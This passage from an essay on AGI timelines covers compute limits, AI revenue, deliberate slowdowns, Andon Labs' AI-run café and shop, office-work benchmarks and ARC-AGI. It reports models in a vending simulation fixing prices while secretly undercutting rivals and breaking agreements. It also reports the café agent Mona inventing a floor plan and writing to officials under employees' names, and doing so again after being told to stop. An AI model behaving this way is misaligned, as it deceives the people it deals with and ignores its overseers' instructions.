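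How far AI research can be checked is still in dispute, and Erdil and Kokotajlo ended their conversation on this question. A small experiment may take only hours, but a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and testing it at full size takes a large share of a company's chips.

### Computing power and chips

The low answer to Wiblin's fourth question, that full automation would only double the rate of progress, assumes that the supply of chips limits progress. Wiblin reads the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview as implying that Anthropic considers computing power much more important to its research than the number of staff. As research problems get harder, companies may also need exponentially more computing power and staff just to maintain the current rate of progress.

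METR's new estimate makes a mere doubling less plausible. If Anthropic is already progressing at twice its old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made the company about 1.8 times as fast while people still do part of the work. Full automation should raise that further. But METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old one. If it is near 1.3, chips could still limit progress nearly as much as Wiblin fears. Mowshowitz, who thinks the AI Futures Project was right to move its forecast earlier, still puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%.

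Wiblin has largely dropped another argument for late dates. In January 2026 he thought much of AI's recent progress came from letting models think longer about each question, which would eventually make them more expensive than people. Redwood Research then found that, on METR's tasks, the cost per successful task had stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost. Models were thinking longer mainly because they were doing bigger tasks. A company could let a model think 30 times as long and still pay no more than it would for a person, although the extra thinking might not help much.

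The supply of chips may become a tighter limit around 2030. The computing power available for AI grows partly because the world makes more and better chips, and partly because AI takes a growing share of them from phones, games and ordinary computers:

growth in AI's computing power = growth in chip production × improvement per chip × growth in AI's share

Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which its share can hardly grow. He estimates that available computing power is currently growing about threefold a year, while the number of machines that print chips is growing by only 20% a year. Suppose, for illustration, that better designs and manufacturing give 40% more computing power per machine each year. Once AI's share stopped growing, its computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.2 × 1.4), and a tenfold increase would take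 4.4 years instead of 2.1.

This would slow AI down without stopping it, and better algorithms could make up for some of the loss. The high prices that AI companies pay for chips also give manufacturers a reason to expand, but the machines are among the most complex ever built, and producing more of them takes time.

A slowdown of this kind would make AGI less likely in any one year of the 2030s than in each of the next few years. Erdil's forecast fits this pattern. If his 20% probability before 2029 and his median of 2040 belong to one distribution, which is only roughly true, he gives about ten percentage points each to 2027 and 2028, then two to three a year until 2040. On this reading, 2027 and 2028 are his most likely single years, so "AGI in 2040" is a poor summary of his view.

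### Slow adoption and fast revenue

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who debated Kokotajlo in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (June 2025), considers AI a "normal technology" that people and institutions will take decades to absorb, as they did with electricity. People who share this view point out that AI has had little visible effect so far on productivity or employment. After Patel published his case for superintelligence by 2030, a reader who uses AI daily at work replied that "this is not what I am seeing at all".

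AI companies' revenue is the best evidence on the other side. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% over six months. Anthropic's monthly revenue in May 2026, multiplied by twelve, was $47 billion, and had been growing at a rate that would make it 85 times larger in a year. Its gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, so it wasn't selling at a loss to grow. The cost of renting a chip from 2022 had also risen by 50% since December 2025, although many better chips were available. One speaker on Epoch AI's podcast said that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people expected "don't seem to exist in practice so far".

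AI companies' revenue can grow fast while productivity figures stay flat. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined annual rate of over $200 billion by the end of 2026, which is only about 0.2% of the world's output. Anthropic's growth rate can't last, because at 85-fold a year its revenue would equal the world's present output in early 2028. Revenue growth was already slowing by November. In Patel's interview with Christiano, which Mowshowitz covers in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the heading of one part is a question about why growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

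Slow adoption mostly delays AI's effects on the economy, but it could also delay AGI itself by reducing the money for new chips. Wiblin estimates that the industry is investing about $600 billion in 2026 and that its data centres will have to bring in about that much every year to give investors a good return. That is three times the $200 billion. If customers are slow to make up the difference, investors may pay for fewer data centres, and training budgets will grow more slowly. A threefold increase in revenue would be enough to prevent this, so revenue doesn't have to keep growing 85-fold.

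### Deliberate slowdowns

AGI could also come late because people decide to hold it back. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. A pause that short at one company barely affects a forecast measured in years. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls the decision expensive and admirable but expects competition to keep such pauses short. Each week a company waits, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI released Astra even though its testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

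A longer slowdown would need rivals to slow down together. In September, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Karpathy all supported Amodei's call to pace the development of the most advanced AI, but President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) reports that three Stanford professors agreed that month that neither companies nor governments can really slow AI at present. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom is considering a special session of the legislature on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* gives its strongest support to a proposal to cap the speed of automated AI research, which would directly limit the feedback loop that Kokotajlo expects in 2027. Newsom's recommendations so far list the cap only as a vague possibility.

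Kokotajlo himself wants a much longer delay. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his team's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both sides comply. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on making it safe. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is also 2040, but Kokotajlo's date is a recommendation rather than a forecast.

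Even a much shorter delay could change a forecast considerably. Suppose somebody thinks superintelligence has a 55% chance of arriving before 2029 if nobody intervenes, and a one in three chance of being prevented from doing so by an agreement. Their overall forecast is then two thirds of 55%, or about 37%.

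## AI agents in charge of shops, cafés and vending machines

Most of the public evidence on how well AI agents handle messy work, such as running a café, comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts them in charge of businesses and publishes what goes wrong. Another project, the AI Village, gives agents shorter jobs, such as organising an event.

| Trial | What the agents control | What people do | Result in money |
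|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated vending machine for a simulated year | Nothing | $500 becomes about $10,000 |
| Café in Stockholm | Permits, hiring, suppliers, menu, orders | Make and serve the coffee | About $18,000 falls to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Brand, stock, prices, opening hours, hiring | Serve customers, handle goods, review dismissals | $94,000 at opening falls to about $60,000 in five months |
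| AI Village | Fundraising, events and other projects | Donate, attend, and in earlier years rescue lost agents | $2,000 raised for charity |

### The simulated vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, an AI model starts with $500, chooses stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers work against it, deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

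Models finished the simulation with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. The best approach is apparently to persuade suppliers to provide stock almost for free, then sell only high-margin goods, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Wiblin thinks any sensible human player would stop to work out how to maximise profit, which the models fail to do. This is a weakness, but a high score would partly reflect skill at exploiting the simulation, since few real suppliers give their goods away.

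Some recent models score lower because their makers trained them to avoid cutthroat tactics. Such tactics appeared to help in a summer 2026 version of the test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 agreed to fix prices while secretly cutting its own, and broke 11 agreements, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

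Even a model that lied freely therefore made less than a fifth of the human estimate. The comparison is rough because competition probably held down the model's profits, but good behaviour is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A low score doesn't prove good behaviour either. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, summarises a test in which Claude Fable 5 underperformed and still formed price-fixing cartels in most runs.

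Real vending machines were also difficult at first. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* talked one agent into giving away its entire stock, which bankrupted the machine. By April 2026, Andon Labs had moved on to giving agents larger businesses to run. "Running vending machines is too easy for them now," it wrote in a launch post quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*.

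### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs signed the lease for the café and put Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, in charge. The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026).

Mona did much of the preparation well. It drew up a prioritised list of tasks from the lease, including the food business registration, the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that within days Mona had advertised jobs, rejected applicants who knew too little about speciality coffee and arranged interviews. Fortune (2026) adds that Mona interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers itself. It hired two baristas, whom it manages through Slack. It also found electricity and broadband suppliers and applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit.

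It could also strike deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

Wiblin puts the café's starting budget at $18,000, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) puts it at more than $21,000, of which less than $5,000 remained in May. After two months the café had $2,000 left, no more than about $3,000 below its balance in the May report. Much of the earlier spending went on one-time set-up costs, so the headline drop of $16,000 makes the day-to-day business look worse than it was.

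Sales are a better guide, and they were falling. The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in its first two weeks, or roughly $330 a day. Wiblin puts total sales by early summer at $10,378. If that is also a two-month figure, the café averaged about $120 a day after the first two weeks. It was still open in November. However, Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded the café's sales.

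### The shop in San Francisco

The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April. Andon Labs took a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by phone and email.

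*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on the shop's website, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* interview in which a clerk describes a less independent manager. He said he almost felt he was running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist", but he also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

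Luna had $94,000 when the shop opened and $64,000 about three months later. The lease costs $7,500 a month, according to Bloomberg figures in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, so three months' rent would account for three quarters of the drop. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even.

By September the balance displayed in the shop was about $60,000, only $4,000 less than roughly two months earlier. That figure probably leaves out some of the costs, so it is a poor substitute for proper accounts. An SFGate reporter who visited that month wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. If so, none was left for rent, and two months' rent alone should have reduced the balance by $15,000.

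### The AI Village

In the AI Village, several models work on real-world projects, together or separately. They have tried to report breaking news and to adopt and clean a park in San Francisco. Their successes are small. They raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment they designed and found 98 subscribers for a newsletter. An event they organised in Dolores Park drew 23 people.

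Wiblin found the project hard to summarise because the models, tasks and software have changed so much over the one to two years it has been running. Earlier models forgot what they were doing or invented facts about their own situation, and achieved nothing without human help. Newer ones are much better, but they spend too much time planning rather than doing the work.

### How the agents fail

The café's most frequent problem was that Mona forgot to do things on time. In the first two weeks, it missed the main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders, one of which arrived at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on his day off. According to PC Gamer, Mona forgot to order bread on some days, so the café had no sandwiches. Luna had the shop ready for opening day but hadn't scheduled anyone to work (SFist, 2026).

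Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

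Many of the odd purchases show a weak grasp of the physical premises. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. Staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches, according to the Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, along with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. Wiblin thought everything on the shelf sounded reasonable for a café to buy, but a barista told The Tico Times (2026) that nothing on the menu used the olive oil, coconut milk or canned tomatoes. Luna has similar trouble with photographs of the shop floor, where it keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking the clerk to remove it.

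Other failures were more serious than ordering too many napkins because they were dishonest. Mona made up the café's floor plan for the outdoor seating application. It also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under another employee's name, and most employers would fire a manager who did that.

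The most serious commercial weakness is that Luna gives almost no thought to long-term strategy. In April, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described empty front windows, no price tags, a seemingly random choice of goods and far too many candles. Five months later, SFGate's reporter still found a hodgepodge of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. A competent shopkeeper who saw so few people come in would have changed the stock, the windows or the whole idea of the shop. When Luna ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom, it put the spare ones on sale, which is resourceful but doesn't give anyone a reason to visit. (Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* says they were toilet seat covers.)

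### What the losses show, and what would count as a pass

The losses are weak evidence that AI agents manage badly. They come from only one café and one shop, and Wiblin believes that a substantial majority of new cafés close within a few years under human owners too. If 60% of comparable cafés lost money in their first year under ordinary managers, and all of them did under hopeless ones, a loss would be only about 1.7 times as likely under a hopeless manager as under an ordinary one. The founders never expected the shop to make much money, and Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled test for finding failures, not a commercial venture.

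The individual mistakes are more informative, because high rent and strong competition don't explain why a manager would miss five deadlines in a fortnight. But some of them may come from the software around the model, which controls what goes into the agent's memory, when the agent checks it and which tools it can use. Luna's attendance policy was in its memory all along, and a single instruction was enough to make it check. An automatic reminder could probably prevent that kind of failure and the missed orders, but it is harder to see how one would help an agent come up with a good idea for a shop.

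In August, Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Andon Labs had already tested the newer Claude Opus 5 on its simulated vending machines. The shop's results therefore show what one model could do with one set of tools, and may understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

Other features of the trials make the agents look more capable than they are. Andon Labs formally employs all the workers and steps in when something goes badly wrong. Clerks and baristas correct the agents' mistakes, and the clerk in San Francisco sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because following them would leave the shop floor unattended. Some customers come only for the novelty of an AI manager, which an ordinary café run by the same agent couldn't rely on.

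Wiblin says that if these businesses became profitable and competed successfully with human managers, he would take it as a major sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs. A convincing result would be a profit over a full year after paying rent, wages and the cost of the AI, without reminders from Andon Labs and without deceiving anyone. Several agents should achieve this at different sites, and do at least as well on average as people given similar premises and the same budget. For Vending-Bench 2, the obvious target is $63,000 a year, although Wiblin isn't sure how much weight the simulation deserves.

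More trials may follow, because in September Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its own software that lets other people put an agent in charge of a business, and opened a waiting list. A quicker experiment would be to put a newer model in charge of the San Francisco shop and change nothing else. Any improvement in ordering, scheduling or choice of stock would then be much easier to attribute to the model.

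## Office and freelance work given to AI agents

Tests of office and freelance work are less realistic than running a shop, but they make it easier to see where agents fail. They give every model dozens or hundreds of jobs and grade each result, whereas a shop can lose money for reasons unrelated to its manager. The results seem to contradict each other, even for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, graders preferred the human answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, only 15.8% of Fable 5's work was good enough for a paying client, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On AA-Briefcase, which hides the facts a model needs among thousands of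 company files, Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026).

The table adds a fourth test, OSWorld 2.0, in which agents carry out long jobs on a computer desktop.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Typical length for a person | Grader | Pass mark | Score at launch | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | 2.3 hours | Experts at launch, AI later | Grader prefers it to a professional's work | 40% to 48% (September 2025) | Human answer preferred under 5% of the time (mid-2026) |
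| AA-Briefcase | Experts in data science, product management and strategy | One piece of work from a project lasting weeks | AI | Meets every requirement | 3% (June 2026) | 1811 points in a ranking of models (December 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid projects by Upwork freelancers | 11.5 hours | Three people | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% (October 2025) | 21.25% (October 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Mostly trained annotators | 1.6 hours | Mostly automatic checks | Meets every checkpoint | 20.6% (June 2026) | 41.7%, with altered tasks and grading |

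### GDPval and its graders

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task requires something a client or manager could use, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. Epoch AI explains that, in the original grading, an expert in the field ranked the model's work against a professional's without knowing which was which.

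Wiblin says the best models won about 40% of these comparisons at launch, while *GDPVAL* (2025), a blog post about the benchmark, gives 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Ties probably explain the difference, since the leaderboard has one measure that counts them and another that doesn't. The appearance of the answers may also have influenced the graders. The Decoder (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons when the answer was a PowerPoint file but only 14% when it was plain text. OpenAI did not explain the gap.

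The figure of under 5% for mid-2026 comes from AI graders. Wiblin accepts that people might have been less generous, but he is confident that the models have improved a lot, because less than a year earlier the AI graders had preferred the human answers. An experiment by the Center for AI Safety weakens this argument by showing that an AI grader can match people's pass rate on older models and still pass far too much work from newer ones. The center built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched the human graders' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, whereas people had accepted 8.33%.

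The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, which supports Wiblin's view that the progress is real. GDPval's documents are also easier for an AI to inspect than the 3D models and videos in the freelance projects, so its graders may be more accurate. OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

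Even a perfect score on GDPval would leave a lot of office work untested. Its 220 public tasks take an expert a median of 2.34 hours and come with a median of one reference file, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do whole professions. GDPval's pass mark is also forgiving, because the model only has to do better than one professional did and can still win if both overlook something.

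### AA-Briefcase and the scattered files

AA-Briefcase removes some of this help. Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months building four business projects, which contain 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 files. The archives hold more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. A model may have to search hundreds of files to write one board presentation, and some of the requirements appear only in those files.

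In the test that Wiblin describes as a full month of work, the models start each task without what they produced for earlier ones, so they never work for a month. They therefore don't have to deal with the consequences of their own mistakes, as a person on a real project would.

Fable 5 completed 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three, and on 31 tasks no model met more than half of the requirements. A careful professional would probably miss some requirements too, so the right comparison is with a person's score, which may be well below 100%.

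Scattered information explains only part of the difficulty. Even the better models passed only about 55% of the checks that needed nothing beyond the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models often missed relevant files or handed in unusable work. Stronger ones more often produced usable work that left out some of what the task required.

Results are similar for legal work. On a test with tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, most models met a majority of the criteria, but Artificial Analysis found that the best model, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 14.2% of tasks.

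Newer models are well ahead of Fable 5's generation. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1811 points, 158 more than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. The points are Elo ratings, in which a 158-point lead means winning roughly 71% of comparisons. Because these ratings rank models against one another, a score of 1811 does not show what share of tasks the model finished and is not comparable with the 3%.

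### Partial credit and full credit

If a project has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it earns 95% partial credit on average but has only a 36% chance (0.95^20) of meeting all 20 and completing the project. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates and for 27 requirements, about the average number of checkpoints in an OSWorld 2.0 task.

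| Chance of meeting each requirement | Partial credit | Full completion, 20 requirements | Full completion, 27 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 12% | 6% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% | 25% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 76% |

When a model goes from completing 90% of a project's parts to 95%, it gains only five points of partial credit but finishes roughly three times as many 20-part projects. A model near the top of the scale can therefore appear to make little progress in partial credit while the number of projects it finishes rises quickly.

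*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports both partial credit and full completion for agents on 108 tasks. In one task, an agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, finds the right amount among messy receipts and matches the purchases to emails and bank records. It then has to copy staff details from an old report, deal with a new email that changes the claim, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 did best overall, with 54.8% partial credit and 20.6% full completion, at about $72 per task.

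These results also show that the simple calculation is wrong to treat checkpoints as independent. An agent that had an independent 54.8% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints would almost never finish a task, yet Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of them. Its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks. If a fifth of the tasks earned full marks, the rest averaged about 43%. A user would find that pattern easier to work with than small errors in every task, provided they could tell in advance which tasks the agent can do.

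OpenAI later reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that figure includes partial credit, so it should be compared with 54.8% rather than 20.6%. Even that comparison is rough. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of agents, OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work offline. In *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same release, that subset has 82 of the 108 tasks.

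Anthropic reported the highest full-completion rate, 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, along with 77.9% partial credit. It had modified the tasks and the grading, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over 20.6% came from the model. Simular AI, which helped create the benchmark, reports 28.25% full completion and 73.0% partial credit for its own agent. The gap between the two agents is about 13 points on full completion but only about five on partial credit.

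The better measure depends on whether unfinished work is still useful. A draft report that lacks one chart is useful because an editor will notice the gap and can fill it in minutes. An expense claim with one wrong amount may be worse than none, since somebody has to recheck every line to find the mistake. An agent that gets things right only some of the time creates the same problem. Artificial Analysis gave models a set of data-analysis tasks five times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 81% of them at least once but only 41% on every attempt. For the 40% it solved only some of the time, a user would have to check each answer, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

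### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring whether a client would pay for an agent's work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected finished projects from freelancers, each with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects, including 3D models, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. Three people judge by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

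The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. By late October 2026, according to Scale Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra 20.83%. That is 51 projects against 50, so the two are effectively level. (For July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives Fable 5 16.1% instead of 15.8%, perhaps because it left out the ten projects that are public: 37 of 230 is 16.1% and 38 of 240 is 15.8%.)

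An eightfold rise in a year is fast, but it reflects changes in the tools and the budget as well as in the models. At launch, each agent could spend $30 on a project. By the July results, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The July setup is still a fair test of what AI can do now.

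If every attempt cost the $150 limit, Fable 5's 15.8% success rate would make each acceptable project cost about $950. The true figure is lower because many attempts cost less, but a client would also have to pay somebody to separate the acceptable projects from the about five in six that were not.

Some of the failures are hard to spot. For one project, an agent had to turn a scanned plan and some site photographs into a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a client would discover only on opening the model. Fable 5's version of an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs still looked unprofessional up close.

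### Why more code may bring few extra releases

Even when an agent's work is usable, it may not lead to many more finished products. Suppose AI lets a software team write 2.8 times as much code, but the team ships only 1.3 times as many releases. The team would then be writing more than twice as much code for each release.

This could happen because, as in AI research, faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of the work, which leaves a backlog of code to review and test. Each release might also contain more than before, which would be a gain, although one might then expect more people to download the software. Either way, the amount of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much more a company produces.

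### Which tasks agents fail

Task length predicts whether an agent will succeed less reliably than METR's time horizons would suggest. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, the success rate didn't fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Fable 5 had succeeded on only 38 projects, which is too few to measure the trend precisely but enough to reveal a steep decline if there had been one.

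Both results make sense if a task's difficulty for agents depends more on the number of connected steps than on the hours it takes a person. A digital artist may spend a day on a picture that a model produces in minutes. A long expense claim takes time because every entry depends on several others, and one mistake spoils the whole claim. Some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, is out of reach for current agents. Of the OSWorld tasks that take people less than half an hour, 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard.

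Scattered or changing information is a more consistent sign that an agent will struggle. It lowered scores in AA-Briefcase, and agents in OSWorld 2.0 were weakest when they had to work out unstated facts, keep track of many items or choose between conflicting records. In one purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules after the agent had started, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often continued with the old plan, whereas a human assistant reading the same messages would probably have started again.

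These tests provide less evidence on how agents handle unclear goals, because most of them state the goal at the start. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and only six OSWorld tasks require asking the user a question. In one of those, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking for the missing financial documents. Scale Labs separately tests whether agents notice missing information and ask for it. The best model scores about 80% on that test, and GPT-6 Astra about 65%. Those scores are well above the pass rates for freelance work, so failing to ask questions may be a smaller obstacle than the work itself.

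Agents also have trouble when they must judge a result by eye or act at the right moment. In one booking task, an agent tried to close an advertisement that kept moving across the screen, which a person would find easy. The agent worked from still screenshots, so the close button had moved by the time it clicked.

The same agent will fail more often at jobs where everything has to be right than at jobs that tolerate some mistakes. An employer can sometimes avoid this by dividing a job into parts and having a person check each one, but this takes up that person's time.

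Progress on these weaknesses will probably be gradual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) used more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers to study over 6,000 tasks, and found that AI improves steadily across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. The tasks were all text-based, so the finding may not hold for 3D design or work on a changing screen.

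Better software around the models may also help. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. In AA-Briefcase, the models with the best-looking work checked it far more often. Fable 5 looked at its pages about 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview often handed in files it had never looked at.

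## Simple questions, reading pictures and household tasks

People are more surprised when AI fails at something any adult can do than when an agent fails at office work, which is hard for people too. One well-known trick question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but a model that follows the usual advice to walk short distances gets it wrong.

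Such questions are poor evidence because one wrong answer doesn't show how often a model makes mistakes, and once a question is famous, companies can train their models to answer it. According to Mollick, GPT-3, a model from 2020, already passed the Winograd questions, which test the same kind of everyday knowledge. A better test gives models many secret puzzles they have never seen and gives people the same ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, runs a series of such tests called ARC-AGI.

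### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winning program in a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. It also reports that language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, made the breakthrough.

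ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The best models scored under 5% that spring. By July 2026, Anthropic's new model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Practice may explain part of this. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles, by accident or by design. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, called green "3", its number in ARC's files, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. A model that has practised on enough similar puzzles has less to work out for itself, though this evidence doesn't mean that Gemini had seen the secret ones.

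ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting and then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 private ones that are harder and deliberately different.

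### What an ARC-AGI-3 score means

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

level score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the AI needs)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The human action count is roughly the median among testers who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

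At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that completed only the first level of four of the 55 games, at human speed, would score about the same. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is true in the sense that some ordinary people can solve each one, but a typical person can't solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Many games had six or more successful players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI had a reason to want a low human score, but it based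 its estimate on the foundation's own records of play.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%, or to 99.9%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score with the standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
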